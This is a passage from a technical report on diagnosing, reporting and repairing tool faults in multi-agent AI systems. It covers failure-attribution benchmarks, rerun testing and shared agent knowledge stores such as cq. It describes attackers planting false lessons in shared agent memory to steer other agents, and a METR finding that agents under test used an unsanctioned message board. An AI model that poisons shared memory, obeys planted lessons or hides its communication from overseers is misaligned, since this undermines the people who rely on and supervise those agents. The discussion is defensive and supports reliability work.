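The 40% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives it in a single sentence. The company did not say how many tools, tasks or runs the figure covers, how long the tasks took before the change, or how much the times varied. It also did not say whether the later agents got more tasks right or only finished sooner, or whether their tasks differed from those the testing agent had tried. Anthropic attributes the gain to agents avoiding most of their earlier mistakes, which is plausible, but one unusually bad tool could have produced a similar figure.

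Repeated trials are good at exposing faults that depend on the input, such as a tool failing on long filenames, but they are worse at exposing plausible wrong answers. The testing agent usually knows no more about the right answer than the agent that will use the tool later, so it helps to include a case where the tester does know the answer. For example, agent B could give the billing project a test that always fails, then call A's test tool. If the tool still prints "no failures", B has found the fault in a minute and didn't need to know anything about tax.

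Testing one tool at a time also can't reveal that a tool is missing. And a new description fixes a fault only as far as a warning can. For example, the description of A's test tool could include a warning that "no failures" may mean that no tests ran. That would help, but someone should still change the tool.

### Letting the working agent complain

The agent doing the work is usually the first to run into a broken tool, and normally it has no way to tell anyone. In *We Gave Our Agent a Vent Tool*, Verbeek (2026) describes how Lovable, a company whose agent builds apps for people who don't program, gave the agent a tool for sending free-text complaints to the engineers' chat. In its first complaint, the agent identified a bug that had been in the code for months. One of its tools could not handle filenames containing special characters, such as non-breaking spaces. The engineers had a fix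 within minutes.

A debugging agent now investigates the complaints and proposes code changes. Verbeek estimates that about 20% of complaints lead to a clear cause and a worthwhile change. Roughly half of the proposed changes are false alarms, but the engineers can dismiss those quickly. About ten fixes a day go into the product. Complaints also surge when the platform has an outage, sometimes before the company's other alarms go off.

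The prompt needed some tuning before the agent complained about the right things. When it encouraged complaints too strongly, the agent reported trivial problems, such as having had to think for a moment. When it was too cautious, the agent would use the same broken tool ten times without reporting it. A few examples of good and bad complaints worked better than detailed criteria. One agent sent 43 complaints from a single project within minutes. It had realised that an earlier complaint was a false alarm and, with no tool for withdrawing it, used the complaint tool to apologise. Each apology was filed as a new complaint, for which the agent then apologised. The system now allows one complaint per message.

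LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) describes a channel for agents that use the company's own MCP tools. The channel, inspired by Lovable's, lets agents report a bug, a missing function, a missing parameter or a confusing error message. After about a week, it had produced more than 100 tickets and merged code changes, including some new tools. LaunchDarkly doesn't say how many complaints were baseless.

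Both accounts are vendors' reports on their own systems, and neither indicates how many faults went unreported. An agent complains only about faults it notices, so a channel with no complaints is not evidence that the tools work. In Kraishan's experiment, agents often accepted a plausible wrong value. Agent A would not have complained about its test tool, since "no failures" was the result it was trying to get.

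### Comparing agents that have different tools

When agents with different tools give different answers to the same question, the difference can expose a fault that neither noticed. *ReSight* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences in a procedure for improving robots' tools. The robots answer questions about what they have seen on earlier rounds, such as where a certain sign hangs or how many phone booths they passed. A working agent answers with a fixed set of tools and a limited number of steps. An explorer agent examines the same stored images but may write programs, install other models and take much longer. Neither agent can see the correct answers.

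A script then flags questions for closer review. It looks for signs of trouble in the working agent's trace, such as repeating an identical call, answering without opening any images, or having to be forced to give a final answer. It also flags every question on which the two agents disagree. The diagnosing agent's instructions describe a flag as "a reason for doubt, not a judgment of correctness". This caution is warranted because the explorer itself was right on only 62.4% of one set of household questions.

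The diagnosing agent also draws up what Che and colleagues call a capability ledger. It lists every operation that the explorer used and puts each into one of four classes, according to what the working agent's tools can do. An operation is direct if an existing tool already returns the same evidence, and composable if a combination of existing tools does. It is partial if a related tool exists but lacks something essential, which the diagnosing agent has to name, and missing if there is no such tool. For each class, the agent has to cite a tool description or a trace. A ledger for Agent A might look like this:

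| Operation (invented example) | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the billing code | Direct | A's file reader returns it |
| Find all code that uses the tax rule | Composable | A can search for the rule's name and open each match |
| Run the tests | Partial | A's tool does not show whether it found any tests |
| See the invoice as the customer receives it | Missing | None of A's tools produces one |

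The ledger keeps the agents from building things they already have. Direct and composable operations need no new tool. For a partial operation, the instructions are to extend the existing tool rather than build a second one. However, the ledger contains only operations that the explorer used, so the last row would be missing if B had never thought of producing an invoice.

In a test on 597 new household questions, the working agent's success rate rose from 37.5% to 65.8% with the tools from this process. When the researchers left out the explorer and built tools from the working agent's traces alone, the success rate was 46.4%. One of those tools was supposed to list every time the robot had picked up or put down an object, but it looked for moments when the robot stood still, so it found the placements and missed the pickups. The traces showed that the working agent had trouble with such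 questions, but a working solution from the explorer made it much easier to build the right tool. The comparison can't show how much the disagreement flags contributed, because removing the explorer also removed its programs and notes. New tools didn't help on a set of 67 yes-or-no questions, where they corrected two answers and made five correct ones wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

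A disagreement between agents doesn't show which tool is faulty, or whether any tool is. In *ReSight*, the working agent ran on GPT-5.6 and the explorer on Claude Opus 5, so they could disagree because of the model, the tools or the time available. Running the same model with both sets of tools would narrow down the cause. Agreement also proves little, since two agents whose file readers cut off a document at the same place will agree about what it says.

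### Where a failure shows and where it starts

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can make a bad decision early and continue without raising an error, with consequences that appear many steps later. By then, the agent has built other work on the mistake, and each later step may be a reasonable response to what came before it.

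*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A group of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a ranking from the web at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and at step 19 the system answered five, when the right answer was six. The retrieved ranking was correct, but the comparing agent had left out the tenth film, *Demon Slayer*, and included the eleventh, *Wonder Woman 1984*. Someone who saw only the wrong count might have suspected the web tool, but repairing it would not have corrected the answer.

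In longer runs, the cause can be much further away. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs and had people mark the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. That step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps followed it. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities, but not the hotel price. An agent can therefore check its work several times, and even correct some mistakes, without finding the one that caused the failure.

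*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which tests whether traces contain enough information for a diagnosis, separates a fault's origin from its activation, the first visible deviation, the later symptom and the final failure. In the billing case, the tool gap originates in the test tool's code or configuration, which someone may have written months before A's run. The fault becomes active when A calls the tool and the tool finds no tests. The first visible deviation is the message "no failures", and the later symptom is A's report that the task is complete. The final failure is a customer with a wrong credit note. A's trace shows the call, the message and the report, but not the origin or the final failure.

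The kinds of causes a diagnosis considers also matter. Much of the research focuses on identifying which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that looking for an agent to blame is sometimes a mistake. It describes a chain in which outdated search results lead to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries out the plan faithfully, and a good reviewer catches the problem late. For the billing code, the standard answer would be "Agent A, at the step where it edited the tax calculation". That answer is correct and is enough to repair the code, but it wouldn't lead anyone to check the test tool.

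*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anomalies in a trace, such as repeated calls or long-winded reasoning, from errors that contributed to the failure and from the failure itself. Its diagnostic agent lists the anomalies but leaves them out of the chain of causes. For each error, the agent estimates whether fixing that error alone would have prevented the failure or made it much less serious.

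### How accurate automated diagnosis is

The standard test for this kind of diagnosis is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). A model reads each run and names the agent responsible and the decisive step. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, an agent usually acts more than once in a run, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step.

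Deng and colleagues ran eight methods on this benchmark with three models from 2026 (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). The simplest method puts the whole trace into one prompt and asks for the answer. Their own method, DeFA, first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each came from and what it led to before choosing an answer. They repeated the comparison on 300 runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. Zhang and colleagues tested different methods on their own longer runs, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

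| Test set | Failed runs | Origin of the errors | Exact step, one prompt | Exact step, best method | Right agent, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Natural | 14.7–17.9% | 48.9–52.7% | 68.5–72.3% |
| Who&When Pro (part) | 300 | Inserted | 68.3–71.7% | 76.3–80.3% | 75.3–85.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Natural | 7.6% | 24.1% | 51.1% |

In each row, the best method is the one that the researchers reporting the result had developed themselves. Stronger models might well do better.

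The high scores on Who&When Pro are probably weak evidence of how well ordinary failures can be traced. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the correct answer certain, but an inserted error may stand out more than a natural one. The runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps across the whole collection, compared with 22.2 in Who&When and 156.3 in LongRCA Bench. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a related problem in a collection that mixes inserted and natural errors. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 only because it did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have changed the ranking.

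The simple prompt is better for finding where to start reading than its step accuracy suggests. On Who&When, it named a step within three of the right one in 60.9% to 72.8% of runs, and DeFA did so in 69.0% to 71.7%. DeFA is mainly better at picking the exact step. In long runs, even the rough location is hard to find. The best method on LongRCA Bench came within five steps of the marked cause in only 37.4% of cases. It named the right agent in 51.1% of cases, but always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would score 40.3%.

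People find this difficult too. When two LongRCA annotators independently marked the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements and dropped cases that stayed ambiguous, so the final labels are better than the initial ones. Still, many failures probably have more than one defensible starting point.

Diagnoses are more useful in aggregate than for individual runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* reports that its three methods were poor at explaining individual runs, but all correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall in the hand-built systems. More detailed traces also help. *TelemetrySuffBench* cites an earlier benchmark in which accuracy improved by up to 76.5% when the trace included the agents' inputs and other context as well as their output. When users of Anthropic's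 research system reported that agents were missing obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or broken tools until they recorded complete traces.

The vendor mabl has reported on its own session reviewer, which reads the whole transcript but has no access to the code. After thousands of sessions, mabl puts the reviewer's accuracy at about 100% for identifying what went wrong (the error message, the tool that failed, the place in the transcript) and about 75–80% for explaining why. These figures are rough, since mabl doesn't explain how it checked them or on how many cases. The gap between them is believable, though, because the transcript contains the error message but the reviewer has to guess at the mechanism behind it.

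In one session, the reviewer reported that an agent kept trying to delete a test step and that the server was failing to delete it. A second agent, which could read the code, found that the deletion had worked. The step was gone by message 463, but another part of the system silently recreated it at message 467. An engineer who believed the reviewer would probably have made the system retry the deletion, which would not have helped. mabl therefore accepts the reviewer's description of the symptom but treats its explanation as a hypothesis, which the agent with code access must confirm or refute before anyone writes a fix.

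### Changing one thing and rerunning

A more direct way to test an explanation is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the failure goes away. When DeFA chooses between suspicious steps, it asks a model whether correcting a step would have turned the failure into a success, but it doesn't try it. Someone who can rerun the agent can find out instead of guessing:

1. List the candidate causes, including faults in the reviewer's own equipment.
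2. Rerun the failed task several times without changing anything.
3. Change one candidate cause, keep everything else the same, and run the task the same number of times.
4. Compare the two sets of results, then go on to the next candidate.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes differential testing as a way to trace a fault's cause. The tester keeps the suspect work the same, changes the agent, setup or environment around it, and checks whether the failure still occurs.

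The result of testing a repair means little without unchanged reruns, because agents don't do the same thing every time. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of seven models in three coding harnesses on a set of hard tasks. When the experimenters replaced the harness, a median of 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail. When they reran the tasks with no change, the median was also 13%. A task that fails once and then passes once after a repair might therefore have passed on a rerun without the repair.

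Repeating the runs makes it less likely that a difference between the original tool and the changed one is due to chance. Suppose a task fails three times with the original tool and passes three times with the changed one. If the change made no difference, the three passes were equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, and only one puts all the passes with the changed tool, so the chance of this result is 1 in 20. It would be 1 in 2 with one run of each tool and 1 in 252 with five of each.

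In the billing example, B should first check whether its own setup is causing its three test failures. It runs the same tests on the code from before A's edit, and they all pass. A missing library on B's side would have made them fail there too, so A's edit is causing the failures.

Next, B asks why A's tool printed "no failures". The tool may be looking in the wrong folder, A may have called it with a filter that matches no test, or the tests may be unable to load in A's environment while the tool hides the error. B calls the tool three times exactly as A did and gets "no failures" each time. Then B corrects the folder and changes nothing else, and the tool reports three failures. When B puts the old folder back and removes the filter instead, the tool prints "no failures" again. The wrong folder is therefore the reason that no tests ran. (There is a second fault in the tool, since it should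 never print "no failures" when it has run nothing, whatever the reason.)

That still doesn't show that the faulty tool is why A delivered wrong code. A might have ignored the failing tests even if it had seen them. To find out, B has A repeat the task five times with the old tool and five times with the corrected one. In this invented case, the credit notes come out right in none of the runs with the old tool and four of the runs with the corrected one. Four successes can be distributed among ten runs in 210 ways, and in five of those all four fall in runs with the corrected tool. If the tool made no difference, the chance of this result would therefore be 5 in 210, or about 2.4%, so the gap in the tool very probably contributed to the failure. One run with the corrected tool still failed, so the repair doesn't guarantee correct code, and deciding whether it is good enough to adopt requires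 a separate test.

All ten runs still round the tax on each line. The reruns rule out the test tool as a cause of the rounding mistake, but they don't identify the actual cause. B could test the wording of the request by replacing the ambiguous sentence with "round only the invoice total" and running A again. But a rerun can only test a cause that someone has thought of, and B read the sentence the same way as A, so B would first have to think of the other meaning.

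Changing one thing at a time can also mislead when two faults each cause the same failure. If A's tool looked in the wrong folder and the tests also couldn't load, correcting only the folder would still leave A without test results, and B might wrongly conclude that the folder was fine. When a change has no effect, it can help to leave it in place while trying the next one. Some tasks are not safe to repeat because the agent sends emails or changes customer records, so they need to be rerun in a copy of the environment.

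When reruns are impossible or don't distinguish between the candidate causes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the cause as unresolved. It also warns that asking several automated readers does not by itself make a diagnosis reliable. For a minor fault that has gone away, a tentative label is good enough for keeping statistics. Even if B had never been able to run A's tool, it could have reported that the tool printed "no failures" for code on which three tests fail, and that the cause was unknown. That report would be more useful to the tool's maintainer than a confident wrong explanation.

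## Reporting a fault to other agents

Agent B now knows that A's test tool looks in the wrong folder and prints "no failures" when it has run no tests. Nobody else benefits until B reports it. The reader may be a person, an agent with different tools, or a fresh copy of B's model that has no memory of the fault.

### What a usable report contains

A good report lets the reader reproduce what B saw, so it needs the tool's name and version, the exact call, the exact result and the result B expected. "The test tool doesn't work" is too vague, because it could describe a tool that prints "no failures" or one that crashes. B's idea of the cause is worth including, but B should mark any guesses. A maintainer who mistakes a guess for a finding may repair the wrong thing, as could have happened with the deletion that mabl's reviewer misread. B should also give the conditions under which it saw the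 fault and mention what it didn't try.

| Part | B's report (invented) |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | `run_tests` 1.4, in Agent A's setup |
| Call | `run_tests(project="billing", filter="tax")`, on the code as A left it |
| Result | "no failures", in three calls out of three |
| Expected result | Three failing tests, which the project's own test command reports for the same code |
| How to reproduce | Put a test that always fails in the project's `tests` folder and call the tool without a filter. It still prints "no failures" |
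| Cause, tested | The tool looks in `test`, but the tests are in `tests`. With the folder corrected, the same call reports three failures |
| Cause, guess | The tool may count failures without checking whether any test ran |
| Conditions | Version 1.4 and the billing project. B has not tried other versions or projects |
| Until the repair | Run the project's own test command and check that it found some tests |

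The report leaves out the credit note error because it is in A's code and the maintainer of the test tool doesn't need to know about it. B reports that error to A separately.

### Where to send it

| Route | Who can check the report | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the affected agent | That agent, by repeating the call | Usually until its conversation ends |
| Ticket to the tool's owner | The owner, who can read and change the tool's code | Until the owner closes it, then as a record |
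| Note in the agents' instructions | Whoever maintains the instructions | Until someone deletes it |
| Store that many agents read | A reviewer before publication, and any reader with the same tool | Until someone removes or replaces it, perhaps long after the repair |

The advantage of a message over a written note is that the other agent can reply. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent, Doug, that had learned with human help to download research papers. The researchers prompted Doug to teach this to Mira, an agent with a different configuration. Mira discovered the limits of its own setup only by running into them. The two agents exchanged several rounds of messages before Doug noticed that their software dependencies didn't match, which Mira would have had to work out alone from a written note.

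A ticket is slower, but it reaches someone who can fix the fault for everybody. The same is true of reporting faults in documentation. *Let’s Help Agents Share Their Work* describes such reports as a key part of the plan for chub, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents. An agent that tries out a page and finds a mistake or a gap can report it to the page's maintainers.

A note in the instructions takes effect at the next session, so agents don't have to wait for the owner. But it takes up space in every session, and agents may ignore it. In the launch post for its own shared store, *cq*, Mozilla.ai argues that adding notes to instruction files and hoping agents follow them "only gets you so far".

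For the billing fault, B should message A, because A's code needs fixing now, and file a ticket with the tool's owner. Until the tool is repaired, a short note in the instructions can warn other agents. The note should cite the ticket so that someone remembers to delete it afterward. A shared store is worth the trouble only if agents elsewhere use the same tool.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for the testing organisation METR that agents under test had used an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This is a good reason to keep every channel between agents visible to people.

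### How cq works

In March 2026, Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, proposed an equivalent for agents of Stack Overflow, the website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) sets out the design of cq, an open-source store of short lessons called knowledge units. The standard example is a payment service that reports success when it has refused a request for arriving too soon after others. Without a shared store, every agent that uses the service has to discover this for itself.

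An agent uses cq through a few tools, and an instruction file tells it when to call them:

1. Before unfamiliar work, or after an error, the agent queries the store with subject tags such as "payments".
2. If it learns something that isn't there, it proposes a new unit.
3. If a unit from the store proves correct, it confirms the unit.
4. If a unit is wrong or out of date, or repeats another one, it flags the unit.

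At the end of a session, the developer can also ask the agent to look back for lessons it missed. An agent in the middle of a long debugging job often doesn't realise that it has learned anything useful to others.

Each unit needs at least one subject tag and three pieces of text: what happened, why it matters and what to do. According to cq's *Schema* page, a unit can also name programming languages and frameworks, but it has no standard field for the version of the tool it describes. (The "version" field refers to cq's own format.) B would have to write "run_tests 1.4" in the text and also label its guess about the cause there.

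A new unit starts with a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, within limits of 0 and 1. After three confirmations and one flag, a unit has a confidence of

0.5 + 3 × 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.65

This is a running score rather than a probability, so it doesn't mean that the lesson is right 65% of the time.

When an agent queries the store, cq calculates how relevant each unit is:

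relevance = 0.55 × subject overlap + 0.15 × language match + 0.15 × framework match + 0.15 × pattern match

Subject overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the query's tags and the unit's tags. The other three are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The Commonplace project, which builds a different knowledge system for agents, examined cq's code in a review also titled *cq* and found that the program ranks local units by relevance times confidence.

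Good tags can therefore make up for poor confidence. Suppose an agent working in Python searches for "testing" and "billing". B's unit has the tags "testing" and "run_tests", so one of three distinct tags matches, and its relevance is 0.55/3 + 0.15 = 0.33. Two confirmations give it a confidence of 0.7, so it scores 0.33 × 0.7 = 0.23. A wrong unit with exactly the right tags has a relevance of 0.70. Even if a flag has lowered its confidence to 0.35, it scores 0.245 and appears above B's.

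The design has three tiers. A local unit is stored in a small database on one machine and needs no approval. An organisation can run a shared server, where other agents can find a unit only after a human reviewer has approved it. The public tier, called the global commons, is meant for lessons that apply anywhere. Before a company's lesson is added to it, an agent removes the company's details and human reviewers check the lesson again. On cq's *Architecture* page, Mozilla.ai describes the public tier as a long-term aim and the other two as built.

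In the version that Commonplace examined, the local program sent its units to the shared server when it started, then deleted its own copies. The server returned only approved units, so an agent could apparently lose access to its own lesson until somebody approved it. Wilson's design would have kept the original available throughout.

Human approval is also a weaker check than it sounds. Wilson acknowledges that a reviewer can judge whether a lesson looks correct and safe but can't reproduce the conditions in which the agent observed it. In *First Line of Defense for cq*, Mozilla.ai also warns that people tend to trust automated suggestions and might approve a unit that contains a password or an internal address. It added a check that classifies proposals as clean, mildly concerning or serious, and offers a rewrite for the serious ones. A person still decides, and Mozilla.ai says the check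 doesn't replace automatic filters on the server.

Wilson distinguishes pitfalls, which no tool can remove, from workarounds, which agents need only because a tool is missing or poor. If many agents in different organisations store workarounds for the same problem, somebody should probably build or repair a tool. This is a sensible use of the data, but the current schema has no standard field for marking a unit as a workaround, so anyone looking for workarounds would have to identify them from the text and tags.

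### cq exchange and Stack Overflow for Agents

Running a server is a nuisance for a single developer, so Mozilla.ai later launched a hosted version. The launch post, *cq exchange*, describes a private space for each user, which their agents can reach from any machine, and free access to the global commons. So far only Mozilla.ai can add units to the commons, but it is working on a way for outsiders to nominate lessons and on separate spaces for organisations. According to its *Introduction* page, cq is at version 0.x and users should expect breaking changes.

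Stack Overflow (2026) announced a beta of Stack Overflow for Agents in June, a service where agents can publish three kinds of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem and what the agent has tried. A TIL ("today I learned") explains how an agent solved a problem, including the failed attempts and the root cause. A Blueprint is a reusable design for a type of system, and it must meet the highest standard because a bad one can mislead every agent that builds such a system.

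An agent has to do more to confirm a solution here than in cq. An agent or developer who tries a published solution reports what worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. Accounts earn reputation for this checking rather than for writing posts. Each agent is also linked to a named person's Stack Overflow account. In the Techstrong TV interview *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, Stack Overflow's head of product says the link is permanent, so an agent that behaves badly damages its owner's reputation.

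It is less clear how firmly the service enforces human approval. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that no post appears without it, but Stack Overflow's announcement describes an instruction file that tells the agent to show its owner the draft first. An agent can overlook an instruction, so anyone who works with confidential code has reason to check whether the service blocks unapproved posts.

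Neither company's launch material shows whether agents do better with its store. Wilson's proposal mentions a lesson confirmed by 847 agents and a saving of about 12,000 tokens, but both figures come from made-up examples. There do not seem to be any independent tests either.

The closest measurements come from research systems in which agents work on the same problem and share notes. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compared two agents that could read each other's conclusions with two that couldn't. The pair with shared notes improved faster and reached a higher average best score, but each version had only three runs. In *CORAL* (2026), access to stored knowledge was correlated with a gain of only 2 percentage points on standard tasks, and the link was much stronger on advanced ones. Part of this correlation may reflect which attempts used the notes. Both results suggest that shared notes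 can help agents with a common goal, but a public store is harder because it has to work for strangers with different tools.

### Wrong lessons

A false lesson in a shared store can mislead every agent that reads it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that agents that had only the shared memory to rely on almost always repeated a false belief if no other entry contradicted it. When they write the belief back to the store, it appears better supported than before. Filtering rules that refused copied claims also refused most true ones, and the model judges that did filter entries halved the damage at best.

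Deleting the original lesson may not remove the error if another agent has already built on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that reuses a stored error from one that builds the error into a new lesson. Suppose B had stopped investigating early and posted "run_tests fails when you use a filter". Another agent might stop using filters, find that its test runs take an hour, and post "run the tests only once a day". Removing B's post would leave the second one in place. Lessons should therefore cite the earlier lessons they rely on, so that whoever corrects one can find those that depend on it.

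Keeping the evidence with the lesson also limits the harm if the lesson is wrong. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered facts in a single agent's memory, and 80% of the altered facts remained at the end of the dialogue. The alterations raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. The experiment used one model and 20 scenes, and the memory was not shared. The same probably applies to a shared store, because an agent that reads B's report can add the failing test and check the fault itself.

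Some lessons are true only where an agent learned them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that sharing an entry must never silently widen its access scope. A similar rule would make sense for the range of cases a lesson covers, but cq's public tier depends on generalizing lessons. In one of Wilson's examples, a company's agents find that one internal service needs a 15-second timeout instead of the documented 5. The public version says that internal services doing batch work may need three times their documented timeout. A person approves the change, so it isn't silent, but nobody has observed that the general claim holds. It would be safer to publish the original conditions with it.

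### Outdated lessons

A lesson can also go out of date. If the owner repairs `run_tests` in version 1.5, an agent that still reads B's warning will keep avoiding a tool that works. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that out-of-date experience made agents less successful, whether it came from an earlier conversation, a memory file, retrieved memory or a skill (a packaged set of instructions). But on tasks that required memory, agents without any experience succeeded only 7% of the time, so discarding all old lessons isn't a solution.

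Agents that have stopped using a faulty tool may not discover on their own that it has been repaired. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of 16 agents. One resource had recovered after a failure, but the shared report still showed no successes for it. With the basic instructions, no agent tried it again. When the instructions described how a resource could recover, some agents did, but the number depended heavily on the report's layout.

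B should therefore name the tool's version in its warning and explain how to tell when the warning no longer applies, for example "repeat the failing-test check after any update". A new version of the tool should trigger a recheck of every lesson about it. Wilson's design instead lowers a unit's confidence if nobody confirms it for 90 days. That would catch forgotten lessons eventually, but a tool can change the day after a confirmation. The current schema also lists no constant for this decay. An agent can flag a unit as stale and add an explanation, but cq never shows the explanation to agents that query the store, so they wouldn't learn from it that version 1.5 fixed the problem.

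### Planted lessons

Someone may write a false lesson on purpose, to promote a product or to make agents do something harmful. The attacker doesn't need access to the shared memory. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), text planted in one agent's private memory can reach shared memory and influence an agent that never saw the original attack.

Wilson proposes several defences for cq, including verified identities, alarms when one contributor writes an unusual amount, and automatic filters. He also warns against relying on deposits that contributors lose for bad lessons, because a rich company could pay to spread advice such as "always use our API". When Commonplace examined the code, neither the identity system nor the filters were running. The working defences were human review, access keys, flags and the separation between tiers.

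The reading agent's setup can add protection. It should treat a stored lesson as a stranger's claim and never let it give the agent permission to do something it couldn't do before. Under cq's own instruction file, agents should take the recommended action as a starting point and verify it. That is good advice, but limits enforced by the setup are safer than relying on the agent to follow it.

### Confirmations that add no evidence

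Suppose Agent A had proposed the lesson "round the tax on each line of an invoice". Five other sessions of the same model might confirm it, because copies of a model tend to read an ambiguous sentence the same way. The lesson's confidence would then rise from 0.5 to the maximum of 1.0, although nobody had asked the customer. It would take four flags to bring it back below 0.5.

Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* page states that three agents from three independent organisations should carry more weight than 800 from two, and that each confirmation records the model family. But in the current schema, a request to confirm a unit contains only the unit's ID, and the unit itself stores only the total number of confirmations. A reader can't tell from these whether five confirmations came from five organisations or all from one developer.

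A better record would keep the confirmations separate. Google Cloud describes a format in which one field records who or what produced an entry and when, and another lists everyone who has checked it, with dates. For agents, the list should also include each one's model, organisation and observations. The store could then count several confirmations from the same model or organisation as one. Agreeing with B's report adds little unless the agent also supplies a new observation, such as "run_tests 1.4, different project, added a failing test, still printed 'no failures'".

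## Changing the setup and testing the change

The maintainer of A's test tool must decide what to change in response to B's report. She could add a warning to the tool's description, repair its code, or tell every agent to run tests from the command line instead. Any of these might help the billing project but cause trouble elsewhere, so she also has to test the change on tasks other than the one that failed.

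### Repairs from narrow to broad

| Repair | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a tool's description | The tool works, but agents choose it or call it wrongly | State the format of a date |
| Make the tool report its failure | The tool returns something plausible after it has failed | Return an error when no tests ran |
| Add or extend a tool | Agents can't get evidence that they need | Produce the invoice as the customer receives it |
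| Change the instructions or memory | Agents have the right tools but don't use them at the right time | "Run the billing tests before reporting the task as complete" |
| Restructure the setup | Narrow repairs conflict, or the steps are in the wrong order | Give two kinds of task separate setups |

The first two repairs affect only the agents that call a particular tool. A new instruction goes into every session, and a new structure can change how agents handle tasks that never failed. The narrowest repair that removes the cause is usually the best one to try first. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which describes a system for editing setups automatically, also favours targeted changes over unrestricted rewriting. The rounding mistake can't be repaired until the customer answers, and that answer could then go into the project's instructions.

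Instructions are easy to overuse, since anyone can add a sentence. In one *HarnessX* experiment, a system improving an agent that dealt with telecom customers added another reminder to the agent's rules in each of five consecutive rounds. The agent's score rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%. The score recovered only after the system replaced all the reminders with a structural change.

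Small edits can also stop helping. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, HarnessX spent four rounds mostly editing the prompt and gained less than one point per round. Each edit came with a prediction of which tasks it would fix or break. The share of predicted changes that happened fell from 80% to 0% over the four rounds, which was a good sign that the system should try a broader repair.

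### How much better descriptions help

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, February 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. A model scored each description against a six-part rubric that included the tool's purpose, its limitations and the meaning of its parameters. The model found at least one defect in 97.1% of descriptions, and 56% did not clearly state what the tool was for.

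A defect here is a departure from the rubric, and it may not hinder agents. To test whether the defects matter, the researchers had a model fill in every component of the descriptions, then ran agents with the original and the fuller versions. The fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they also increased the number of steps by a median of 67.46% and made results worse in 16.67% of cases.

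That improvement takes quite a few more steps. Suppose an agent completes half its tasks and takes 10 steps on each. If both medians applied to it, it would complete 55.85% of its tasks and take 16.7 steps on each, or about 30 steps per completed task instead of 20.

Shorter descriptions often worked just as well. Leaving out the examples caused no significant loss in performance for any combination of model and subject area, though no single set of components was best for all of them. Correcting the part of a description that misleads agents therefore seems better than filling in every component.

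Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that returns share prices. Its description gives agents a choice between a preset period and "start and end", but doesn't name the date parameters or specify their format. An agent that needs prices from around last March therefore requests several years of data, which makes its answers slow and expensive. A modified version takes `start_date` and `end_date` in a stated format, so the agent requests only the days it needs.

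### Repairing the billing test tool

A's test tool needs more than a better description. Correcting the folder is enough for the billing project, but the tool would still mislead the next agent whose tests are somewhere unexpected. The maintainer therefore also adds a check that comes before the tool counts failures:

```
if tests_run == 0:
    return error("No tests ran. This is not a pass. "
                 f"Folder: {folder}. Filter: {filter}.")
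```

The message gives the folder and the filter because the agent can check both itself. She also makes the tool print the number of tests that ran, since "no failures" would be misleading if the tool had run only three tests out of 41. Then she tries both versions in situations where she knows the right result:

| Situation (invented) | Old tool | Repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 41 tests fail | "no failures" | "41 tests ran, 3 failed" |
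| All 41 tests pass | "no failures" | "41 tests ran, 0 failed" |
| The filter matches no test | "no failures" | Error with the folder and filter |
| The tests can't load | "no failures" | Error with the reason |

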